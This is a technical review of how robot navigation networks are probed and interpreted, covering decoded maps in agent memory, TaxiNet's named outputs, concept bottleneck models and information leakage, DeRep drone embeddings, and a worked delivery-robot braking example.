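The agents have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory state detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Guessing would give 50%. Another probe was trained with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, and the 10 units with the largest weights, out of 3,072, were enough for 96% accuracy. On a t-SNE map of those 10 units, the agents' steps formed four groups: collisions, forward moves without a collision, and two kinds of turn.

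A collision is simple to detect. If the last action was "forward" and the agent's position has barely changed, it hit something. The current input doesn't include the previous position, so the memory has to contribute. But the paper compares the probe only with guessing, and an untrained network's memory might also retain enough of the last position for the probe to work. The researchers also didn't fix the 10 units at constant values to see whether the agent would stop following walls.

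Researchers trained a decoder to predict which areas within 2.5 m of a navigation agent's route were free, using only the agent's final memory state. As a baseline, they did the same with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same route. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true maps by dividing the area the maps share by the area that at least one of them covers. In buildings that neither the agent nor the decoder had trained in, the average score was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained network.

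If the predicted and true free areas are the same size, an overlap of 32.5% means that about half of the predicted area is correct, while 12.5% means that 22% is. The predicted maps also come partly from what the decoder learned about buildings. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often predicted a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, although the agent may never have touched that second wall. Both decoders could learn such regularities, so the 20-point gap between their scores is much better evidence about the memory than either score alone.

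In another experiment, one agent navigated to its goal, and the researchers then gave its final memory state to a second agent of the same design, which they had trained to navigate with such memories. The second agent started where the first had started and achieved a path efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

Part of that improvement arose because the second agent attempted only routes that the first had completed, which excluded some of the hardest ones. To isolate the memory's effect, the researchers also trained second agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network. The agent with the transplanted memory beat both by 13 points of path efficiency and 4 points of success, so 13 points is a fairer estimate of the memory's contribution to path efficiency than 22.

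The second agent cut detours out of the first agent's route and sometimes crossed places where the first had never been. It did equally well when it had to return from the goal to the start. A stored list of actions would not easily explain this, so the memory must contain something about the layout.

But the memory held only a partial record of the drive. Another decoder used the memory state to estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier. Its average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when it received the memory of a different drive. The errors were larger for positions on loops that had led nowhere, which may help explain the second agent's shortcuts.

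The transplant is stronger evidence than a decoded map, because a controller drove better with the memory. However, during its own training, the second agent could learn to use whatever the memory contained. The experiment therefore shows that the memory holds the layout in a form a controller can learn to use, but not that the first agent used it in the same way.

### Why maps were harder to find in agents with a depth camera

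An agent that can see obstacles should have more information for building a map, so one might expect its map to be easier to decode. The researchers repeated the map test on an agent with a depth camera and got mixed results:

| | Trained agent | Untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Map overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on free and blocked areas. Training improved it by almost 9 points but slightly reduced the overlap. The paper concludes that the test provides no convincing evidence either way.

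The two scores can disagree because they penalize mistakes differently. Suppose 43% of the cells on a map are free, and a decoder marks every cell as free. Its overlap with the true free area is 43%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the level expected by chance, because it gets every free cell right and every blocked cell wrong. The untrained agent's scores are close to this pattern, so its decoder may have done little more than mark most cells as free. If so, balanced accuracy is the more informative score, and it favours the trained agent. Whether this happened depends on how much of the maps was free, which the paper doesn't report.

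The researchers' explanation is that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent without a camera has to remember a wall to avoid it, but an agent with a depth camera can look at the wall and turn, so it relies less on memory. The researchers add that an agent with a camera might keep a sparser record, such as which places connect, and fill in the details from what it sees.

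Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with a Mole*, describe how training could produce this effect. Suppose a robot has driven around a pillar and is now about to hit it. If the pillar is in view, training can correct the command by improving the robot's reaction to the current image. If it is out of view, the correction has to travel back through many steps of memory to when the robot last saw the pillar, and it weakens along the way. A robot that usually sees its obstacles will therefore learn to react to them long before it learns to remember them.

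This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two kinds of agent doesn't test it. The depth agent had a different network and different training buildings, and the researchers also tested its decoder in different buildings. Any of these differences could have changed the scores. A cleaner test would be to train the same agent several times, switching off its camera for a different share of the time in each version. If the explanation is right, more time without the camera should produce maps that are easier to decode.

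The good maps that Janny and colleagues found in a robot with depth sensors don't contradict it either. Their decoder had to cover only a small square around the robot, while the depth agent's had to cover everything near its whole route. A robot that keeps track of its immediate surroundings and gradually forgets the rest would do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

### Whether easier decoding goes with better navigation

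Bono and colleagues turned their argument into a training method. A robot with a camera drives through a simulated building and, at regular points, passes its memory state to a helper that receives no images. The helper learns to reach several places 3 to 5 m away, most of which can't be reached in a straight line, by copying the shortest routes. Training adjusts the robot's memory to reduce errors in the helper's actions, so the memory has to hold the information the helper needs. The helper is not needed after training.

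They then trained decoders to predict a map from the memory states of four robots. They measured how much the decoded maps overlapped with the true ones. They also picked 10 reachable places on each true map and checked whether a planner could find a route to them on the decoded map. Navigation success was measured in a separate test of the same four training methods.

| How the memory was trained | Map overlap | Routes found on the decoded map | Navigation success | Navigation success with added noise |
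|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 31.0% | 37.9% | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| Imitation, memory cleared between episodes | 25.5% | 45.2% | 90.3% | 85.1% |
| Imitation, memory carried over | 11.9% | 13.2% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Imitation and the helper | 19.8% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 90.9% |

The robot trained only on reward had the most accurate map but navigated worst. A planner found far more routes on the helper-trained robot's map, although that map had lower overlap. To see how this can happen, suppose two rooms of 100 free cells each are joined by a doorway of 2 cells. A map that misses only the doorway has an overlap of 99%, but a planner can't find a route between the rooms. A map that makes both rooms too small but keeps a path through the doorway could have an overlap of 66% and still allow a route.

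Bono and colleagues conclude that their method produces a memory suited to navigation rather than reconstruction. The decoded maps in the last two rows support this conclusion, but the rows also show that the quality of a decoded map is only loosely related to how well a robot navigates. When the memory carried over between episodes, the decoder recovered almost nothing useful, and with added noise the overlap fell to 1.1%. Yet this robot navigated nearly as well as the one trained with the helper, both with and without noise. Its memory may have held the layout in a form the decoder couldn't extract, or the robot may have navigated without it.

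Making the helper blind also brings only a modest benefit. Most of the improvement over ordinary imitation came from the extra short episodes, which the third robot in the table used without a blind helper. In 11 episodes on a real robot, the helper-trained version succeeded 9 times, the imitation version 8 times and the reward-only version 5 times. The difference of one episode between the first two is too small to show which is better.

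Another robot had to reconstruct the map during training, which should make the map easy to decode. This raised navigation success in clean simulation to 94.9%, from 92.0% with imitation on the same episodes. With added noise, success was nearly the same, at 76.7% with reconstruction and 76.0% with imitation.

Singh and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Scene-graph training made free space easier to decode and also improved navigation. In simulated rooms that neither robot had trained in, the success rate rose from 41.0% to 53.4%. But the training could have improved the two separately. It also taught the robot about objects, and the robot became much less likely to stop at the wrong one. The robot ended 45.0% of attempts too early without scene-graph training and 14.9% with it, so better knowledge of free space may have contributed little to the higher success rate.

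Two variations support this caution. Removing objects from the graph as soon as they left the robot's view reduced success to 34.8%, which is worse than with no graph. In another set of houses, training the memory to predict which objects were visible reduced success from 62.4% to 54.8%, even though visible objects are relevant to a robot that searches for objects.

The broadest evidence for a link between probe scores and control performance comes from robot arms. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine vision networks, including ones trained on labelled photographs, unlabelled images, image generation and videos of people handling objects. Linear probes used a single image of a simulated scene to predict the position, orientation, size and material of each object, the lighting, and the pose of the arm.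 For the object properties, the software specified which part of the image the probe used. The researchers then trained arm controllers on each vision network and compared the probe scores with the controllers' success.

Probe scores correlated strongly with success in all three simulators, which together covered 84 tasks. They predicted success better than earlier measures, such as how well a network separates objects from the background. The ranking also held for two tasks on a real robot arm. Researchers can therefore use probing to choose a vision network with little computation, before training any controller.

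The correlation is weaker evidence that controllers need the quantities the probes decode, because a network trained on more varied images may be better at everything, which would raise both scores. With only nine networks, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.67 to pass a 5% significance test, and one unusual network can change it considerably. To combine the quantities, the researchers score each one so that the worst network gets 0 and the best gets 1, however small the difference between them. Accuracies of 98%, 98.5% and 99% on material would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and this small difference would count as much as a large one in position error.

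The two sets of results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Dong and colleagues compared vision networks that differ greatly in what they extract from an image. No controller can make up for information that a vision network discards, so these large differences should affect success. Bono and colleagues compared different ways of training a memory on the same task. Those robots all navigated fairly well, so each had presumably kept enough information to navigate, and the remaining differences in the decoded maps mattered little.

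LCLA's robot also drove well, although obstacle distance could barely be recovered from its embedding with linear probes. An engineer can therefore use probe scores to reject a vision network that clearly lacks something the task requires, but among networks that already drive well, the one with the highest score won't necessarily drive best.

### What is known about walls, and about small embeddings

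There is good evidence that memory states can contain the layout near a robot. Researchers have decoded free space from several systems with different sensors and training methods, including one on a real robot. The evidence that this information comes from training is weaker. It is clearest for the agents without a camera, which had a large advantage over an untrained network, and for the object-searching robot in iSEE.

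These studies decoded collisions, free places and maps, but none reports how many centimetres off a probe was in estimating the distance to the left wall. A map can look right while every wall is 20 cm out of place. That error would matter more than the room's overall shape to a robot passing through a doorway with 10 cm to spare on each side.

It is even less clear whether controllers use the layout. Wiping or transplanting a whole memory changes everything in it at once, so these experiments can't isolate the layout's effect. The ablations in iSEE did not settle the question either.

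Almost none of these findings concern very small embeddings. The memory states had 512 numbers in Bono and colleagues' robots, 1,024 per layer in the real robot, and 3,072 in the agents without a camera. Dong and colleagues probed single images, but they used large general-purpose vision networks and robot arms. The closest result is that 10 units were enough to detect collisions, but the researchers selected those 10 from 3,072, and a collision is a single yes/no fact.

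The results may not carry over, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an embedding has 8 coordinates, and noise limits each to 32 distinguishable levels. It can then carry at most 40 bits about an image. Two wall distances of up to 5 m, each to the nearest 10 cm, need about 11 bits, so they would fit easily. A 3 m by 3 m map with 10 cm cells has 900 cells, and 40 bits can describe it only if most rooms follow a few simple patterns.

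The same robot could still build a detailed map in its memory state, because every new image adds information. So if a robot has 8 or 32 numbers between its camera and controller, an engineer has to probe those numbers directly.

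## Training the embedding to carry named quantities

Designers can avoid some of this work by deciding before training what the embedding's numbers should mean. If training ties one coordinate to the distance to the left wall in metres, an engineer can read that distance during a drive and compare it with a lidar measurement. After a crash, the engineer can use the recorded value to tell whether the robot misjudged the distance or judged it correctly but steered badly. An operator can also replace a wrong value with the right one, and a safety rule can use the coordinate directly.

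### TaxiNet: a runway system with two named outputs

Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway, is a well-documented example. A camera on the right wing feeds the vision network, which outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

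Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator, varying the aircraft's starting position, the weather and the time of day. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

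To find out which part was at fault, the researchers replaced the network's two outputs with the true distance and angle, then repeated the failed runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the vision network had caused all the failures. This test is possible only because the outputs represent named quantities. An engineer would have no true values to substitute for an unconstrained embedding of 256 numbers.

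The researchers then looked for the cause of the network's errors. Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. Another version, trained on more evenly spread conditions, succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%, but it still had trouble where a second runway crosses the first and hides its markings.

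Named outputs also make it possible to calculate the risk of an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, defined safety as the aircraft staying within 8 m of the centreline and pointing no more than 35 degrees away from it. They divided the positions into five bands and the headings into three. Using 11,108 images, they counted how often the network output each band when a given band was correct. They then combined these frequencies with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft would exceed either limit within a given number of steps.

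For example, suppose the aircraft is in the outermost band on the left and pointing further left. In their model, it leaves the taxiway at the next step if the controller steers straight ahead. The controller does that only if the network reports both "centre" and "straight". The network reported "centre" for 38.2% of the images from that band, and "straight" for 4.3% of the images in which the aircraft pointed left. The model treats the two errors as independent, so the probability is

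$$0.382 \times 0.043 = 0.016 ,$$

or 1.6%. But a shadow could easily cause both errors at once. If every heading error coincided with a position error, the probability would be 4.3%.

The calculation also assumes that the aircraft operates in the conditions shown in the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images but only 53.87% in dark ones. The paper therefore measured the errors separately for each lighting condition.

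A clearly named output can still be wrong. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes cases in which TaxiNet mistook other runway markings for the centreline. It also reports that the size of the network's error poorly predicted whether the aircraft would fail. This makes sense because a 2 m error matters much more near the edge of the runway than in the middle.

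### What three designs guarantee

Designers use three main methods to make an embedding carry named quantities, with very different guarantees. Suppose they want a robot's 32-number embedding to carry the left clearance $l$ and the right clearance $r$.

| Design | What training ensures | What the controller may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Extra decoder | A decoder can recover $l$ and $r$ from the embedding, as accurately as its test error indicates | Ignore both clearances and use anything else in the embedding |
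| Named coordinates with a free side channel | Two particular coordinates estimate $l$ and $r$ | Ignore those two and use the other 30 |
| Strict bottleneck | Only the estimates of $l$ and $r$ reach the controller | Ignore one of them, or use other information hidden in the two numbers |

An extra decoder is a second network that predicts the clearances from the embedding. Training uses its errors to adjust the vision network, so the embedding is likely to carry the clearances, though they may be spread over all 32 coordinates. Like a successful probe, an accurate decoder shows that the clearances can be recovered from the embedding, but it does not guarantee that the controller uses them.

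With named coordinates and a side channel, an engineer can read the clearances directly, but the controller may not depend on the named coordinates. If one of the 30 free coordinates equals $l - r$, the controller can set its turning rate to half that number. Overwriting the coordinate for $l$ would then not change the steering.

A strict bottleneck limits what the controller can use, provided no other path leads from the camera to the controller. If two images produce the same two numbers, and the goal, the robot's own state and any memory are also the same, the controller has to give the same command. But naming a number doesn't restrict what it encodes, so if the number called "left clearance" also changes slightly with the colour of the floor, the robot can react to that colour.

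### From affordance indicators to concept bottlenecks

DeepDriving, which researchers at Princeton presented in 2015, was an early driving system with a strict bottleneck. Its vision network turned each image into 13 numbers called affordance indicators, such as the car's angle to the road and its distances to the lane markings and to nearby cars. A simple hand-coded controller then drove a car in a racing simulator using only these numbers and the car's speed.

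Outside robotics, researchers call such a system a concept bottleneck model. One network $g$ predicts named quantities $c$, the concepts, from an image $x$. A second network $f$ predicts the answer $y$ from the concepts alone. On a robot, $y$ would be the motion command. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to 2009 and credits Koh and colleagues (2020) with introducing three ways to train such a model.

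In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts and never receives the output of $g$. In sequential training, engineers train $g$ first and then train $f$ on its predictions. In joint training, both networks learn together by minimising

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c) + \mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)), y) ,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the concepts and the second penalises errors in the answer. If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing ties the numbers to the concepts, and the result is an ordinary unconstrained embedding.

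Several recent systems bring these ideas to robots and reinforcement learning. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a concept bottleneck for a robot arm and makes the decisions with a decision tree. The paper argues that the step from concepts to decision can be hard to follow even when the concepts are named. That problem matters little for a controller that subtracts two clearances, but more for one that combines 20 quantities in a neural network.

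*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds an extra decoder. A vision-language model marks the objects relevant to the task, and the policy has to reconstruct these marks as a side task. The policy does not receive the marks as input because they are sometimes wrong. The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts at a task with a real robot arm.

*Prism* (2026) places a bottleneck in a program that plays the board game Go. The bottleneck's concepts have numbers instead of names, so someone still has to work out what each one means. To measure how much each concept mattered, *Prism* replaced the program's moves with random legal ones whenever that concept was active. Doing this for a concept active in 15.4% of positions cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%, but for the most common concept, active in 33.0%, it lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points. However, the test mainly shows in which positions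 good moves matter, and it would give similar results even if the concepts had no humanly recognisable meaning.

It is also unclear how much concept bottlenecks help people in practice. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that researchers who use them in reinforcement learning rarely test their interpretability with human users.

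### DeRep: reconstruction and reachability compared

*DeRep* directly compares unconstrained embeddings with ones trained with an extra decoder. Jin and Shimada used the same vision network design throughout and trained it on about 1.15 million depth images from scanned buildings. They trained one version to reconstruct the depth image, another to predict which nearby map cells the drone could reach and how many steps away they were, and the full DeRep version to do both.

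The full version adds a depth-reconstruction loss to the two reachability losses given earlier. To balance the three, which differ greatly in size, the training objective replaces each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ with

$$e^{-\lambda_i}\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda_i ,$$

apart from a constant factor, and learns $\lambda_i$ along with the network. For a given loss, this expression is smallest when $e^{-\lambda_i} = 1/\mathcal{L}_i$. Training therefore gives small losses large weights, so none of the three dominates merely because of its units.

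The last row here adds the full version to the earlier comparison of decoders trained on frozen embeddings:

| Training objective | Depth reconstruction error | Reachability accuracy | Step-distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.0012 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Reachability only | 0.0043 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Both (DeRep) | 0.0021 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

Adding reachability to reconstruction removed almost a quarter of the classification errors but made the reconstruction less accurate. The full version kept nearly all of the reachability information and had about half the reconstruction error of the reachability-only version.

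Next, Jin and Shimada trained controllers on the frozen embeddings with reinforcement learning, using three training runs for each. They tested the drones among familiar obstacles, tilted obstacles, and concave ones shaped like an L, a U or a cross. They also corrupted the depth images by adding random noise, deleting pixels and rounding the distances. The table gives average success rates, including those of a vision network trained together with its controller:

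| Vision network trained on | Familiar | Tilted | Concave | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driving reward, with the controller | 33.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Reconstruction only | 67.3% | 59.3% | 31.2% | 65.2% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| Reachability only | 68.7% | 63.3% | 56.2% | 68.4% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| Both (DeRep) | 84.0% | 77.3% | 52.5% | 86.5% | 74.5% | 50.1% |

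Among familiar obstacles, the success rate rose from 67.3% with the reconstruction objective alone to 84.0% with reconstruction and reachability together. Reachability alone gave only 68.7%, so the improvement requires both. The two versions trained on reachability were equally good at revealing which cells the drone could reach, yet their success rates differed by 15 points. The controller must therefore benefit from something that the reachability map leaves out. That something is plausibly fine geometry, which the map lacks and which Jin and Shimada designed the reconstruction objective to preserve.

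Reachability seems to help most when the drone meets new conditions. With concave obstacles, both versions trained on reachability beat reconstruction by more than 20 points. A drone may need a long detour around a U-shaped obstacle, so it helps to know which free areas connect. But the results varied widely between training runs. DeRep's 21-point advantage over reconstruction is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the 17-point advantage with familiar obstacles. At high noise, reachability alone did best, and its 24-point lead over reconstruction is about four times the standard error.

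When the controllers learned by imitation instead, the differences were smaller. DeRep succeeded in 37.7% of episodes, reachability alone in 37.5% and reconstruction in 31.2%. With the full version, the drone also reached its goal without a collision in three real indoor set-ups, one with a person walking through. The researchers didn't fly the other versions there, so these flights don't show how much reachability training helped.

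DeRep's training does not make its embedding readable. Jin and Shimada discard both decoders before training the controller, which receives 256 unnamed numbers. An engineer could keep the reachability decoder and display its map during a flight, but the controller doesn't receive that map. The engineer would still need a probe to find where the embedding encodes reachability, and an ablation to test whether the controller uses it.

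### Labels, missing quantities and lost performance

Training an embedding to carry named quantities requires labels for the vision network's whole training set, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that enough labels are often unavailable. Researchers then use vision-language models to generate substitute labels, which can contain errors. The problem is minor for distances and free space, which a simulator can label, but harder for quantities such as whether a person is about to step into the corridor. Probing also needs labels, but usually far fewer, because a small probe has much less to learn than a vision network.

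Labels for a robot's decisions are also hard to collect. Seong and Shim (2024), in *Self-Supervised Interpretable End-to-End Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, discuss driving networks with a separate branch for each task, such as going straight or turning left. Someone has to label the recorded drives by task, even though the human driver never stated those decisions. Their network, MoNet, forms internal decisions without such labels, and a classifier added after training translates them into named tasks. On a small car in real corridors, MoNet distinguished between tasks 7% to 28% better than the comparison networks. This supports probing when the designers can't easily say in advance what to label.

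A more serious objection is that the list of named quantities may leave out something the robot needs. A strict bottleneck with only two wall clearances cannot represent a chair in the middle of the corridor. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how a short list affects accuracy in a bird-recognition task. With 22 named attributes, such as whether the wings are black, a strict bottleneck identified the species correctly in 47.6% of images. Adding a side channel of 500 free numbers raised this to 73.3%.

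Such a large side channel could make the named attributes irrelevant. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that penalises wrong answers after all the named values have been replaced with the true ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(c, u), y\big) ,$$

where $c$ contains the true attributes and $u$ the free numbers. Without this term, correcting wrong attributes barely improved the answers of a model with a large side channel. With it, corrections helped.

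The term also made the model rely on the attributes much as a strict bottleneck does. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in this model and in a strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the term, only 2.0 matched. This is good evidence that the model with the side channel uses the named attributes, but it clearly uses the free numbers too, or its accuracy would not be so much higher. Such a model may be acceptable if the aim is to let people correct mistakes, but it is less useful for proving that a robot always brakes in time, because the free numbers could override the named ones.

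Forcing an embedding to carry named quantities does not always reduce performance. *Prism* found no measurable loss from its bottleneck, and DeRep's extra decoder improved flying. The performance of a strict bottleneck depends mostly on whether its list of quantities is complete. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking this first by training the second network on the true concepts alone. For a robot, that means training a controller in simulation on the true clearances. If no controller drives well with perfect values, a vision network that estimates the same quantities won't solve the problem.

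### How a named number can carry something else

Even with a strict bottleneck, a named number can carry information about something other than the quantity it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a robot's vision network outputs the probability that a wall blocks the way ahead. During joint training, the network could learn to output 0.61 if a chair stands to the right and 0.62 if it stands to the left. Both values mean "probably blocked", so the accuracy for walls doesn't change. But the controller could learn to turn left at 0.61 and right at 0.62. An engineer reading the values wouldn't know that they also encode the chair's position.

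A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. A probability rounded to two decimals can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. Joint training rewards the network for using this spare capacity whenever doing so improves the answer.

Leakage can occur even if the vision network learns nothing about the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on images of handwritten digits to output the probability that the digit is a four and the probability that it is a five. They then trained a second network to decide from these probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The images contained no fours or fives, so the true answers were always "no" and useless for the task. Yet the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

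This worked because each probability depends on how close an image is to the network's boundary between "four" and "not a four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so the two images get slightly different probabilities. Those differences contain information about the digit, although nobody trained the first network to preserve it.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent yes/no quantities were true. A network given the true values of only two quantities reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with only two named outputs reached 0.999, so those outputs must also have carried the third quantity. Adding a free coordinate for the missing quantity didn't reliably fix this. The free coordinate often failed to represent that quantity, and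 the named outputs still carried information about each other.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the same point more generally: a coordinate that predicts a concept may also encode other things. To get a real bottleneck, a designer therefore has to limit what each coordinate encodes, as well as train it to predict the right quantity.

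### Testing for leakage

An engineer can test the controller by replacing the predicted values with the true ones, as Fremont and colleagues did with TaxiNet. If the robot drives worse with the true clearances, its controller was probably relying on other information in the predicted values. A constant error in the predicted distances can have the same effect, so the engineer should rule that out first. If the vision network always reports 10 cm too much, the controller may have learned to subtract 10 cm, and correct values would then make the robot stay too far from the wall.

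Parisini and colleagues show why accuracy alone is not enough by comparing two models that both predicted the concepts and the final answer with 100% accuracy. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, one model remained as accurate as a classifier trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 points below it. The second model had learned to predict the answer from small variations in the concept values. A model that passes this test may still leak information through its concept values, since replacing them with the true values may not lower its accuracy.

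Another test compares the exact values with rounded ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much the exact values $\hat c$ reveal about the answer $y$ once the yes/no values $c$ are known:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c) ,$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the chair example, suppose the robot turns left in half of the "blocked" frames and right in the other half. Knowing only "blocked" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the turn. If 0.61 always means left and 0.62 always means right, the exact value leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

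Some of the extra information that this measure counts may be legitimate. A robot should probably slow down more at a wall probability of 0.95 than at 0.55, and the yes/no value doesn't distinguish them. Checking what the extra information predicts can help show whether it is legitimate. If a probe can recover the position of chairs from the wall probability, then the wall probability is clearly carrying information it shouldn't.

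A low leakage score can also be misleading if the controller has another source of information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four kinds of concept model, and one scored almost zero. That model predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't need to carry extra information. Before measuring leakage, an engineer should check that no path from the camera to the controller bypasses the named values.

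### Reducing leakage

Independent training removes the main incentive to leak. A controller trained only on true clearances can't learn to use the small variations that a vision network might add, because it never receives them. But it also doesn't learn to handle wrong values. Designers can address this by adding random errors to the true clearances during training, as long as the errors are unrelated to anything else in the scene.

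Rounding limits how much information a number can carry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts that were deliberately unrelated to the answer. A model that used exact probabilities was still highly accurate, because of leakage. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no lowered its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts. To keep some information about uncertainty, the paper's method runs the concept network several times with random units switched off, rounds each result to yes or no, and averages the predictions.

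Yes/no values are too coarse for distances, but a designer can round distances to the nearest 10 cm. The two wall distances then carry only about 11 bits, as calculated earlier, which leaves far less room for hidden information than two unrounded numbers. Rounding is less effective if the bottleneck has many values. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could capture a surprising amount about an image, so a map with 900 free-or-blocked cells could still carry a lot of information besides the layout.

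If the designers need joint training, they can give the concept errors more weight. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, and that too much weight made the model worse at its task. Leakage also increased when the second network was too simple. For example, if the right command depends on the product of two distances but the controller can only add them, training may distort the distances to compensate. A more flexible controller avoids this, but its decisions are harder to follow.

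Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty that discourages each coordinate from keeping information unrelated to its concept. This may suit continuous distances better than coarse rounding does. But the penalty is only one term in the training loss, so the engineer still has to test the finished network.

### Choosing for an indoor delivery robot

Suppose a company is developing a robot that delivers parcels in office buildings at 1 m/s. Its prototype has an unconstrained embedding of 32 numbers and completes 96% of simulated deliveries. The company wants to show that the robot will stop before hitting anything ahead. The numbers in this example are invented.

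The designers begin by training controllers on true values from the simulator, without a vision network:

| Quantities the controller receives | Deliveries completed |
|---|---|
| Distances ahead, left and right | 81% |
| The same, plus the position and width of the nearest doorway | 90% |
| The same, plus the position of the nearest person | 95% |

The third list is nearly sufficient, so a strict bottleneck is realistic. The designers train a vision network to estimate these quantities, and the complete robot finishes 93% of its deliveries. That is three percentage points lower than the prototype, but every value the controller receives from the camera now has a name.

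The designers can now base the braking rule on one of those values, the distance ahead. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s², it needs $1^2/(2 \times 1) = 0.5$ m to stop from its full speed of 1 m/s. A delay of 0.2 s adds 0.2 m. If the vision network overestimates the distance by at most 0.2 m in the test buildings, the robot has to start braking when the estimate falls to 0.9 m. The company can check this rule by measuring how much the network overestimates the distance. TaxiNet's results in dark images suggest that it should measure this separately for dim corridors, glass doors and people.

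Proving that a learned controller follows such a rule is harder. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a car with a vision network that estimates the distance to an obstacle and a learned controller that sets the braking from that distance and the car's speed. The paper treats this as an unsolved benchmark. The delivery company can make its task easier by writing the braking rule by hand and letting it override the learned controller.

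If the robot had completed only 81% of deliveries with the best list, a strict bottleneck would have caused too many failures. The designers could then have let the steering use all 32 numbers and had the handwritten rule limit the speed using only the named distance ahead. The argument that the robot would stop in time would still have depended on one readable number, but the designers would have needed probes and ablations to understand the steering.

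The choice is different if hundreds of these robots are already in service. Retraining the vision network could change how they behave everywhere, so the company would have to repeat all its tests. It makes more sense to train a probe on the existing embedding to estimate the distance ahead. If the probe is accurate to within 0.2 m in new buildings, the company can use its output in the same braking rule and leave the vision network and controller unchanged.

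The probe and the controller would still share one vision network, so if the network missed a glass door, both would miss it. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass, would be a useful independent check. If the probe is inaccurate and a larger network trained directly on the images does much better, the company has a good reason to retrain the vision network with the distance ahead as a named output.
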